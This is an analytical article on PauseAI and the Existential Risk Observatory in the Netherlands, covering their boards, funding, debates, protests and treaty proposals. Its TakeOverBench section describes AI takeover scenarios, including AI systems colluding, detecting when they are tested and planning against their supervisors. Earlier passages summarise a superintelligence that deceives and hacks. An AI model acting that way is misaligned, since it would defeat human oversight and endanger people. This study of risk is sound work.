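# PauseAI Netherlands and the Existential Risk Observatory in the Dutch AI risk community

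## The two organisations and the people who connect them

PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory are small Dutch non-profits that campaign about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. The Observatory, in Amsterdam, works through the press, public debates, surveys and policy papers. Otto Barten directs the Observatory and sits on PauseAI's board.

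Both organisations are concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss includes outcomes in which people survive but never regain control over their future, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. The usual argument about AI is roughly that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the aims its makers intend. If a system pursued other aims and was better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and programming, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. The Existential Risk Observatory puts the chance of human extinction, from all causes, at one in six over the next hundred years. The philosopher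 Toby Ord gave the same figure in *The Precipice* (2020), but for all existential catastrophes, including those short of extinction.

### The Existential Risk Observatory

Barten founded the Observatory in May 2021. He had trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, worked as a consultant, and started and sold a company for the smart charging of electric cars. The Observatory introduced itself on 12 August 2021 on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Barten was president of its three-member board, with the entrepreneur Joep Sauren as treasurer and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a Dutch publishing house, as secretary. A conference organiser, two researchers and a marketer worked under them.

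The founders of the Existential Risk Observatory observed that people who study existential risk mostly do research and leave the general public uninformed. They expected wider awareness to bring talent, money and new institutes into the field and to give the subject more priority. By the end of March 2022, they aimed to increase the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned "existential risk" in a relevant context by at least 25 per cent. They started in the Netherlands because they had their contacts there. If the method worked, they meant to copy it in other countries or let others do so.

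They had also considered whether telling people about extinction might cause panic or passivity, or turn the subject into a party-political fight. They answered that newspapers and popular books had already covered the subject, and that they had seen little sign of such harm in the social media responses to that coverage. This evidence is fairly thin, because replies under an article come only from people who chose to reply, and politicisation could take years to show.

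At that point the Observatory funded itself, but it received a grant within a year. In the first half of 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), where a panel of evaluators advises wealthy donors, recommended that Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, give it $44,000. In an appeal for donations in about November 2024, Barten listed three institutional supporters: the same fund; the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism; and the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank in Brussels. He described the amounts as relatively modest.

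### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, Meindertsma put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI. PauseAI's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Supporters met on the chat platform Discord, and volunteers in other countries started their own groups.

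PauseAI had no legal entity for its first nine months. Its foundation, Stichting PauseAI, was established on 13 February 2024, and PauseAI's *Legal Information* page gives the foundation's goal as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI." The foundation has ANBI status, the Dutch tax category for charities that serve the public interest, so donors can deduct their gifts. PauseAI dates this status to the day the foundation was established, but an earlier copy of the page listed the application as pending, so the tax authority apparently backdated its approval.

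In December 2025 Maxime Fournes became chief executive of PauseAI, as the organisation announced in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer, had joined in November 2023 and had led the French branch. Meindertsma stayed on as chair of the board. By PauseAI's account, a loose leadership team of around twenty people had set the direction until then, with different members attending different meetings. A small paid executive team took over that role and reports to the board.

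As a result, PauseAI is now Dutch mainly in its legal seat and its board. Fournes became known in the French media, and the British, French and German chapters are among the most active.

### Barten's seat on the PauseAI board

That board has three members. PauseAI lists Meindertsma as chair, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Barten as secretary. They are unpaid but may claim expenses.

The secretary's seat on the board carries more power than the title suggests because the organisation is a foundation (*stichting*). According to GiveRadar's *Stichting Open*, an entry in an online charity directory, a Dutch foundation has a board that governs it and no members. In a Dutch association, the members can vote the board out at a general meeting. A foundation has no such meeting, so the board makes the final decisions unless the statutes create a separate supervisory body. The board approves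 the budget, enters into contracts and hires or dismisses the management, and in many foundations it also chooses its own successors. Volunteering for PauseAI therefore does not by itself give someone a vote on who sits on the board.

PauseAI's board manages the money the organisation receives, so Barten shares responsibility for how it is spent. He presumably also had a say in appointing Fournes, although PauseAI does not say how the board reached that decision or when Barten joined the board.

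This is limited evidence that the two organisations are closely tied. The seat lets the Observatory's director help govern PauseAI, but PauseAI gets no vote in the Observatory unless someone from PauseAI sits on the Observatory's board. The 2021 board had nobody from PauseAI, which did not yet exist, and it is unclear who sits on the board today. Organisations that share a board member can also have separate budgets, staff and policies, and these two ask governments for different things. PauseAI asks for a pause, while the Observatory asks for a treaty whose halt would take effect only once a danger point is near.

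The overlap makes it harder to treat the two organisations as independent voices. When Barten argues in public for restrictions on AI, he speaks as both the head of the Observatory and an officer of PauseAI Netherlands. TIME's *Otto Barten* author page identifies him only as director of the Observatory. A journalist or member of parliament who heard the same concern from both organisations would be wrong to count it as two separate judgements, or would at least be overcounting. The two organisations have also published a joint article and built a website together, TakeOverBench.

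Dutch law has a safeguard against the narrower problem of divided loyalty. Since July 2021, a foundation's board member whose personal interest conflicts with the foundation's must stay out of the discussion and the vote. The rule would matter if, for example, PauseAI's board considered a grant to the Observatory, though there is no sign that it ever has.

### What "PauseAI Netherlands" refers to

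"PauseAI Netherlands" here means PauseAI's activity in the Netherlands, whoever organises it. The name can be confusing because PauseAI is a Dutch foundation but has no visible Dutch chapter. The foundation, Stichting PauseAI, also calls itself PauseAI Global and coordinates an international federation of chapters that run their own campaigns under a common name. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.

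In early 2026 PauseAI named chapter leaders in twelve countries, including Spain, Sweden, Kenya and Nigeria, and listed the head of the British chapter among its central leadership. It named nobody for the Netherlands. Barten and van den Ingh have "NL" after their names, but they are listed under the global board, so the letters probably indicate their location, not a chapter they run. As of December 2026, no Dutch chapter leader or separate Dutch website is known.

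There has still been activity in the Netherlands. The central organisation announced the Amsterdam demonstration of 13 December 2025 in its newsletter, in the same issue that introduced Fournes, and PauseAI later reported it as its own event, with around 25 people present. A national chapter would normally have done this if a working one had existed. PauseAI's history may explain why there was none, though this is a guess. It began as an initiative in a single country, and the people who might have built a Dutch chapter were busy building the international organisation. The Dutch founders never needed to set up a separate group to take part, as people in other countries did.

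Money may also have been a factor. PauseAI UK, which has a full-time organiser, costs around £100,000 a year and relied on PauseAI Global for its funding until mid-2026. Supporting a second chapter on that scale would have been difficult given the federation's finances.

### Money and staff

PauseAI says it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than fifteen countries. That averages less than $200,000 a year over three years, so the British chapter alone, at its present size, would use more than half of an average year's budget. The total probably excludes in-kind support. PauseAI also has a Google grant of $10,000 a month in advertising, worth $120,000 a year if fully used.

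PauseAI received an early contribution from Tallinn, who was already a donor to the Observatory. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed his $20,000 contribution, which was recommended through a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants. In 2025, money from the Future of Life Institute allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid positions. At that time it counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. Its Discord server has had more than 2,000 members, while PauseAI reports "100+" active volunteers. The volunteer figure is the better guide to what the organisation can do, because joining a chat server takes only a minute.

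By mid-2026 PauseAI was running short of money. It announced that its funds would last until October and that it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive, which would cover the executive team and two training conferences. Its growth plan needed about $1 million a year. When a reader asked what the chapters knew about this, Fournes replied that PauseAI had just heard of a significant donation that should make the funds last longer. No later statement about PauseAI's reserves is known, so it is unclear how much longer. The foundation's first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and PauseAI promised an annual report within six months of that date, so proper accounts should exist by now. Until they are available, the only source for the $600,000 figure is people who were fundraising when they gave it.

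The Observatory's size is harder to estimate. Its LinkedIn profile lists 2 to 10 employees, the only staff figure more recent than the 2021 team list, and it has no known published budget total. The best evidence of its spending is the price list in the appeal of late 2024. Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for two articles in leading media and ten in lesser outlets, $20,000 for one public debate and $18,000 for one policy paper. He also reported four articles in *TIME* and about twenty other media items over the previous two years, and four debates in total. At his prices, the media work would have cost about $70,000 and the debates $80,000. If the debates fell within the same two years, that makes about $75,000 a year, compared with an average of up to $200,000 for PauseAI. These figures are based on a fundraiser's round numbers and leave out policy research, and Barten warned that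 he could not cleanly separate the media work from the rest. Even so, they suggest that the Observatory spent much less than PauseAI.

The Observatory was no more financially secure. Barten wrote that it had money for about five months, which would have lasted until the spring of 2025. Neither organisation appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), although the fund notes that the list covers most, but not necessarily all, of its recommendations. The Observatory's sources of funding since then are unknown.

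Funders loosely connect the two organisations. Tallinn has funded both and has spoken at the Observatory's debates. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's backer in 2025, has spoken at them too. This is weak evidence that the two organisations coordinate, since Tallinn's 2023 grant round alone had more than a hundred recipients, including research groups with no interest in campaigning. It does show how small the pool of donors is, because both organisations operate with only a few months of funds left and have had to ask some of the same people for help.

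## What the two have done together: debates, a joint article and a website on AI takeover

Apart from the 2023 joint article and the 2026 website, most known contact between the two organisations was at Observatory events where someone from PauseAI spoke. PauseAI ran its own protests, often in the same weeks and about the same summits.

### The Amsterdam debates

In early 2023 the Observatory held a public evening on AI and existential risk at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. The exact date is unknown, but Barten posted an account of it on 19 April, so it was before Meindertsma founded PauseAI. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the leading undergraduate textbook on AI, gave the main talk by video link. A panel of five followed. Pakhuis de Zwijger's *Existential risks of artificial intelligence* lists two members of parliament: Queeny Rajkowski of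 the centre-right VVD, then the largest party in government, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The other three were Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a consultant from the interior ministry, and a doctoral student in AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory reported that all 320 seats were booked. Tickets were free, so attendance may have been lower. The budget was under €2,000, most of it for the venue, but two senior team members also put in roughly four weeks of full-time work over three months. That work may explain why Barten later gave a much higher figure for the cost of a debate.

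The organisers said openly that they expected the experts to influence the politicians. They wrote the panel questions themselves and sent them round in advance. They chose not to invite a sceptic, because one might have made it harder to reach their goals and the opposing view already appeared in many other debates and articles. Several attendees complained that they would have preferred more of a debate, since most of the panel agreed. The organisers still thought they had mostly been right, but acknowledged that an evening less focused on policy might benefit from prominent sceptics. The complaint seems fair, because two politicians who had to form a view on a disputed question heard one of the best-known scientists on one side and nobody of similar standing on the other.

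Both members of parliament asked for a follow-up meeting with the panel and the organisers, and one proposed "what politics should do" as the topic. A journalist in the audience said that AI existential risk "is now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell for a Dutch newspaper. The organisers warned against reading too much into this, because AI was one of fifty issues for a busy politician. They wrote their account within weeks of the debate, and it is unclear whether the follow-up meeting took place or led to anything. Before the debate, parliament had passed a motion asking for more AI safety research, so the motion was not a result of the debate.

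The second evening probably took place between June and early August 2023. Pakhuis de Zwijger announced it after PauseAI's protests in Brussels and London had made the news, but before a Dutch protest had taken place. Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, opened the evening remotely. Meindertsma then joined a panel with Brakel and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the social-liberal party D66. Dekker-Abdulaziz had filed a motion for more scientific research on AI safety, which parliament accepted unanimously. It was probably the motion that preceded the first debate. Pakhuis de Zwijger also promised experts in AI ethics, a field in which many criticize the focus on extinction, but named none. No figures for attendance or cost are known.

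The Observatory also hosted PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, alone at an undated evening that Pakhuis de Zwijger advertised. He was to speak for an hour about his work and how worried people could become activists. The talk went further than the panel because it gave PauseAI an audience from which to recruit.

### The article in TIME

On 20 July 2023 TIME published "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction", which Barten and Meindertsma wrote together as heads of their organisations.

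Barten and Meindertsma begin with human-level AI, which they define as AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. Those tasks include AI research, so a human-level system could improve AI, and the improved system could do the same again. There is no known scientific limit at which this loop must stop. It could lead to a superintelligence that outsmarts people as people outsmart insects. Such a system could pursue almost any goal by hacking computers, deceiving people on a large scale or paying them. If its goal conflicted with human interests, people might die out as a side effect, as animal species do when people grow food and expand their economies.

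Barten and Meindertsma then consider whether companies could make the technology safe while they continue to develop it. The leading companies rely on alignment, which means making a system act according to human values even if nobody can control it any more. Barten and Meindertsma reply that people disagree about values, and that the head of OpenAI may want something completely different from a textile worker in Bangladesh. Even values that everyone shared could have unforeseen effects, as the steam engine did on the climate. The technical problem is also unsolved, because a model can learn one goal in training and pursue another in the real world. Competition makes these problems worse. OpenAI tested and adjusted GPT-4 for seven months before release, while Google released a rival model a few months later without mentioning similar tests. People usually solve hard problems by trial and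 error, but after a first failure with a superintelligence there might be no chance to try again.

From this they conclude that governments should prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation needed for training, and would adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The authors consider the ban enforceable because only large companies and data centres could train such models. The United States and Britain could act first, at short notice. A treaty could follow at the summit that Britain was planning for the autumn, preferably with China present. In the longer term, rules on hardware could keep consumer chips out of large training runs. Companies could resume only when regulators were convinced that a particular model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. No government imposed the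 limit, and companies have since trained many models stronger than GPT-4.

The weakest step in the article's argument is the claim that greater intelligence guarantees victory. The article compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, which an ordinary player can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. Barten reposted the text on the effective altruism forum, where one reader called this a bad analogy. The reader said they could easily beat Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, if it had to play without its queen, and would lose to an angry bear in a cage despite having a PhD. A bad starting position can outweigh intelligence. Carlsen also has a long record of wins to predict from, while there is no such record for wars between people and AI. Another reader answered that an AI would have other advantages, since it has absorbed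 nearly all the world's information and would be so fast that people would be like plants to it. This reader also asked what could count as proof, short of a global catastrophe.

The objection weakens the article's confident prediction that people would lose, but it weakens the case for a pause less. If extinction is at stake, even a modest chance of losing could justify a halt. The dispute then depends on how large that chance is and on the downsides of a halt, which the article hardly discusses. People would have to wait for any medical or economic benefits of better models for as long as regulators remained unconvinced.

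Four months later, the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* published a more hostile Dutch response to the two men's ideas, though not to the article itself. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), Van Heezik (2023) described them as followers of an international movement with money from technology billionaires. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, argued in Van Heezik's piece that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms and gives technology companies a convenient way to avoid regulation. He also saw no scientific evidence for the extinction scenarios. Meindertsma asked how much the missing evidence mattered when the risk was so serious.

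The TIME article asks governments to forbid the companies' most ambitious projects, so the charge about regulation fits it badly. Dobbe even shares some of the article's doubts about alignment, arguing that safety depends on how people use a thing and that not even a hammer is safe in itself. The charge about distraction is harder to answer, and Meindertsma's own choices partly support it. He helped start a Dutch petition on AI in June 2023, and he told van Heezik that his first draft put more emphasis on existential risk. He shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would otherwise have signed. Even so, the digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab refused to sign. Meindertsma saw no conflict between the two kinds of concern, and said he worried most about criminals using AI to hack computer systems, which would not require superintelligence.

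### Talks and protests around the AI summits

Both organisations campaigned around the British summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. PauseAI had already protested in the Netherlands that summer. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, announced a one-hour protest at Wijnhaven in The Hague on 11 August and later reported speeches, flyers and conversations with residents. Protesters met in The Hague again on 21 October, as part of what PauseAI billed as the largest AI safety protest to date, with seven locations in six countries. No attendance figure is known for either Dutch protest.

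PauseAI asked for rules that apply before a company starts training a model, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to support a pause in principle, and the summit's guests to put safety before economic growth. In its announcement of the October protest, PauseAI described the destruction of humanity as "likely", but the average estimates it cited were 14 to 40 per cent, which would make that outcome less likely than not.

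Meanwhile the Observatory worked with Conjecture to organise talks. The speakers on the first evening, at Conway Hall in London on 10 October, were the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the British member of parliament Robert Buckland and Leahy. It drew over 250 people, according to the Observatory's *Announcing #AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*. The second was on 31 October, just outside Bletchley Park, in a hall with 260 places. The Observatory listed Russell and Leahy as the main speakers, and Tallinn, Tegmark and Brakel on the panel. Ron Roozendaal, a senior official for digitalisation at the Dutch interior ministry, was to join them.

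The next day PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park itself and called for "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) quoted Meindertsma, who praised Britain for taking the lead but said a sense of urgency was missing. *New Scientist* covered the protest.

The two events were a day apart and in nearly the same place, but there is no sign that the organisations planned them together. The Observatory's partner was Conjecture, and its announcement of the talks did not mention the protest. Keeping the events separate probably suited the Observatory, since a civil servant can join a panel far more easily than a demonstration.

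After the summit, the Observatory invited academics and policymakers for drinks at a café in The Hague. Barten explained what the summit meant for the Netherlands, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute spoke about the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Nobody from PauseAI was on the programme. The Observatory counted 32 people at the event.

The next summit was in Seoul in May 2024. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported PauseAI protests in thirteen countries on 13 May, with about 20 people in London. The Netherlands was not among the six countries Gordon named, so it is unclear whether Dutch supporters took part. On 21 May the Observatory held an online session with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Announcing the AI Safety Summit Talks with Yoshua Bengio*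 listed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, on the panel. This was the closest that the summit events came to a joint one, but PauseAI US is separate from the Dutch foundation. *AI summit in Korea* (2024), by the Millennium Project, a network of futurists, confirms that the session with Bengio went ahead. The co-chair of the network's British branch moderated it.

Bengio spoke for the Observatory again in Paris, around the AI Action Summit of February 2025. PauseAI coordinated another round of international protests for the summit. Barten hosted the Observatory's event, and an official from the Dutch foreign ministry sat on the panel. The event had 48 registrations, far fewer than the talks in England.

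Journalists, including writers from *TIME*, *The Economist* and the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, sat on the Observatory's panels at all three summits. The Observatory hoped to influence their reporting, so an event could serve its purpose even with a small audience. PauseAI had to attract reporters from outside with a crowd and placards.

### TakeOverBench

The second joint product came two and a half years after the first. On 22 January 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Barten, 2026) announced a website that tracks how close AI is to taking control away from people. PauseAI and the Observatory collected published scores from existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. They then connected those scores to possible takeovers.

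They took a list of nine dangerous capabilities from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, or copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running

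TakeOverBench's makers then reviewed dozens of public benchmarks and matched these capabilities with the ones they judged most rigorous and relevant, giving the reasons for each choice and its limitations. In April 2026 the home page named only eight capabilities, and it is unclear why deception was left out.

The last step connects the capabilities to four scenarios. TakeOverBench links seven capabilities to a takeover with weapons of mass destruction and six to a takeover through persuasion and manipulation. A takeover by an AI that improves itself requires only one capability, AI development. In the fourth scenario, AI systems in powerful positions collude, which requires situational awareness, political strategy and long-horizon planning.

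In the collusion scenario, companies and governments have put AI systems in charge of important decisions. To collude, the systems would need situational awareness to recognise who supervises them and when they are being tested, political strategy to work out which people and institutions stand in their way, and long-horizon planning to keep to a plan over weeks or months. Visitors to the website can look up the benchmarks for each capability and see how quickly the scores are rising. If models did well on planning and awareness but badly on political strategy, they would still lack a capability that this scenario requires. The choice of capabilities is open to dispute because it leaves out deception, although colluding systems would presumably have to hide their plans from people.

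The scores also depend on the makers' choices. One of the benchmarks comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before a model fails half the time. TakeOverBench had set 100 per cent at eight hours. On the day of the release, Thomas Kwa of METR objected that eight hours was too little for a takeover and that METR's working lower bound was 40. He later softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold, and pointed out that people can hardly start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week of work. The contributor who had collected most of the data agreed that eight hours was somewhat arbitrary, and a 40-hour scale was live by 29 January. The change would have lowered the score of a model that could manage four-hour tasks from 50 per cent to 10.

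Another reader asked what the percentages on the main graph meant, and whether a score of 100 per cent was a prediction of takeover. "Not really," Barten replied. For nearly all the benchmarks, the score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and nobody knows at what level of capability a takeover becomes possible. Barten added that the makers had just tested the site on 15 people and almost all of them understood what it measured, so he did not plan to change much. Those 15 had a technical background, but the site is also meant for policymakers and the public, who could easily misread a line climbing towards 100 per cent under the word "takeover" as showing how close a takeover is.

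The makers also posted *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader worried that less cautious companies would train their models to do well on these tests. Barten answered that companies mostly pursue profit, and that many of the tests measure skills that are dangerous but not very profitable, such as those for biological weapons. He said companies already train towards the profitable tests and could do so without the website, since all the tests existed before it. He also thought that better information for researchers, policymakers and the public would outweigh the risk, but conceded that this was not obvious. His best point is that the tests already existed, but a public ranking could still add some incentive, and a company that trained for the test alone would make its model look more dangerous than it was.

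Gaps in the data can have the opposite effect, because the graphs show the best published score, which may be well below what the best model can do. A reader noticed that most of the top scores belonged to Anthropic's Claude models, and the contributor explained that this was partly because Anthropic publishes more results than its competitors. Barten acknowledged that nobody had run RepliBench, a test of self-proliferation, on new models for almost a year. To draw attention to such delays, the site shows how many months ago each benchmark was last updated.

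It is uncertain whether the makers have kept the site up to date. Barten promised updates when better research became available, but the only substantial revision known is the new METR scale, and the latest known copy of the site dates from April 2026. Companies have released several stronger models since then, so graphs from that spring would now understate what AI can do. The research that Barten hoped would improve the scenarios was still in progress at the end of May, when it was presented at the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!* in London. The Observatory is doing this research with the Future of Life Institute and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but not with PauseAI.

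## Protest and research-based advocacy compared: the ASML demonstration and the treaty proposal

The two organisations pressure different people. PauseAI's Amsterdam protest of 13 December 2025 called on the Dutch government and ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, to cut off the supply of chip-making machines to the superintelligence race. The Observatory has put more effort into a treaty text for diplomats.

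### The ASML demonstration

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer circuits. The most advanced AI chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML builds the machines that use it. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) confirms the monopoly and notes that ASML needs an export licence for these machines. One company and one government can therefore hold up nearly the whole supply of advanced AI chips. PauseAI argues that without ASML, "there is no quick path to superintelligence."

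PauseAI wants ASML to supply only customers who meet three conditions:

- They commit to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements.
- They let an independent commission verify that they comply.
- They require the same from their own business customers.

The last condition would have to produce most of the effect, because ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to AI companies. The chipmakers make chips for designers such as Nvidia, whose products end up in the data centres where AI companies train their models. TSMC would give up nothing by promising not to build superintelligence. The demand would only work if every company in the chain passed the terms on and someone inspected the last one. In its announcement of the protest, PauseAI assigned the inspections to a Dutch regulator, which would have had to check data centres on other continents.

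PauseAI points out that ASML already blocks exports to China and Russia on national security grounds. This precedent is weaker than it seems, because the Dutch government approved a licence for EUV exports to China in 2018 and the restrictions followed American pressure. PauseAI's conditions would mainly affect American companies, so the Netherlands would probably have to act against Washington's wishes. A halt to sales would also leave existing machines running. PauseAI mentions that ASML can shut them down remotely, but the group's conditions cover only supply.

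The central organisation announced the protest, and Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, may have run it. PauseAI named him as the host on an undated sign-up page for an Amsterdam demonstration, probably this one. A German organiser would fit the lack of a visible Dutch chapter. On the page, PauseAI promised a permit, signs and snacks, and said the protesters would not block traffic. It hoped that media coverage would show how fragile the chip supply chain is and how feasible a global treaty would be, but it mentioned no coverage in its own report of the day.

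A published objection to using ASML in this way came seven months later, in response to Barten rather than the protest. In the newspaper *De Volkskrant*, Barten and Kritika Maheshwari had proposed that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, sustainably, safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, an editorial in the trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, van Gerven (2026) called their concerns justified but argued that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

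This objection applies only partly to PauseAI, which also wants a treaty. PauseAI's first condition even presupposes one, since ASML's customers would have to commit to a moratorium that no government had adopted. If states agreed on a moratorium, ASML's monopoly would help them enforce it. Without an agreement, the Netherlands alone would be imposing a moratorium on other countries' companies, which would give those countries a reason to fund a rival to ASML. Building a rival could take many years, and PauseAI might welcome the delay, but the Netherlands could use up its leverage before a treaty existed.

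The Observatory's director also proposed a version of the protesters' idea in an op-ed in a national newspaper. PauseAI asks for a specific commitment that an inspector could check. The op-ed's terms are less precise, and a buyer and a government could argue for years about what counts as "sustainable" or "democratically controlled" AI.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

On 15 November 2024, TIME published Barten's proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Barten wrote that many people find PauseAI's global pause politically unpalatable, because human-level AI may still be far off and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. He added that a breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might nevertheless make human-level AI possible within a few months of training. He therefore wanted governments to sign the treaty now and halt AI development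 later. His proposal built on "if-then commitments", in which the parties agree in advance what they will do if an AI system shows a particular dangerous capability. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in *Science*.

The treaty's signatories would have to include at least the United States and China. They would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that had happened. Barten chose them because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the companies. The treaty would still allow narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, and any general model whose developer could show a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below,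 say, 0.002 per cent a year. Barten described this as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

That threshold is less strict than the comparison suggests, because losing control of an AI model could kill far more people than a reactor accident does. At one chance in 50,000 a year, the expected toll would be roughly 160,000 deaths a year for each model if losing control meant that everyone died. It is also unclear how a developer could demonstrate so small a risk. Reactor engineers can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

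Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed other proposals and turned the idea into more detailed provisions. The institutes would set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. Public examiners with access to a model's inner workings would test any model above the threshold at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and governments would track chips through customs data, remote monitoring and inspections. Unlike several rival proposals, this one would not let an international laboratory continue above the threshold.

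In the TIME version, one alarm would stop all potentially unsafe training, while in the paper the institutes judge each model separately. The paper also leaves the burden of proof unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the pause applies if they determine that it does pose one. These rules lead to different outcomes when the tests are inconclusive, which may be most of the time, because Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Requiring the institutes to be convinced of safety first might stop nearly every model above the threshold, bringing the treaty close to PauseAI's pause, whereas requiring them to find an unacceptable risk first would let most training continue.

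In its own proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls on governments to ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), took over 10^25 calculations to train, or could be expected to outperform GPT-4. All UN member states would sign the treaty, and an international agency would approve large training runs, but PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately. If the alignment problem turned out to be unsolvable, the ban would be permanent. PauseAI also suggests preparing limits on hardware progress, including lithography, which is ASML's business.

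The pause would burden companies from the first day, since they would have to stop training successors to all their leading models. A government would give up little by signing the conditional treaty, especially if it thinks dangerous AI is decades away. This makes the treaty easier to win support for, but it postpones the hard decision about whether to halt training.

A reader on the effective altruism forum called the article's original headline, "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem", clickbait, because the safety institutes would have to work out the crucial details later. Barten replied that the headline came from TIME, and he changed it on the forum. He still believed a solution existed, but said he was only outlining it and that others would have to fill in a lot, including "the crucial question of when to pause".

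The reply concedes most of the point. An outline can still be useful, because states that disagree about how near the danger is could agree on who will judge it. But the institutes would have to warn of danger just when the models were most valuable. If Barten is right that a breakthrough could lead to human-level AI within months, they would also have very little time to do so. They are independent of the companies, but they answer to governments that may want to win the race themselves.

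In a 2023 TIME article with Meindertsma, Barten called for an immediate pause. He is not known to have repeated that call since he proposed the treaty, but he has kept asking for a conditional pause. In March 2025, in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, he described the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when the institutes judge its risks unacceptable. Two months later, in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, he urged the US and China to negotiate such a treaty. The export restrictions he proposed in 2026 would not depend on the institutes finding the risks unacceptable, and he sits on the board of an organisation that demands a pause now. He may therefore disagree with PauseAI more about what governments will sign than about what would be safe.

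### PauseAI's case for organised voters

In mid-2026 PauseAI argued that good policy proposals are not enough, because even a politician whom experts have convinced that AI is dangerous has little reason to act if no voters care about it. Its main example was Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants to organise concerned voters in many countries before a crisis creates a brief chance for a treaty. It mostly leaves drafting laws to policy organisations, and sees protests as a way to show politicians how many people care and how seriously, not as acts of defiance.

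This also helps explain why PauseAI's demand is so blunt. PauseAI said it would give up the pause for a better instrument, but that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". The Observatory's proposed treaty, with its audits and adjustable thresholds, is too detailed for a protest slogan.

Very few people attended the protest in Amsterdam, which is a weakness if protests are meant to show numbers. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. PauseAI also mentioned that governments reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong movement of voters behind it, which counts against its theory. It answered that companies and states have far stronger incentives to continue with AI than they had with cloning. That seems right, but it also means the movement would have to be much larger than it is now.

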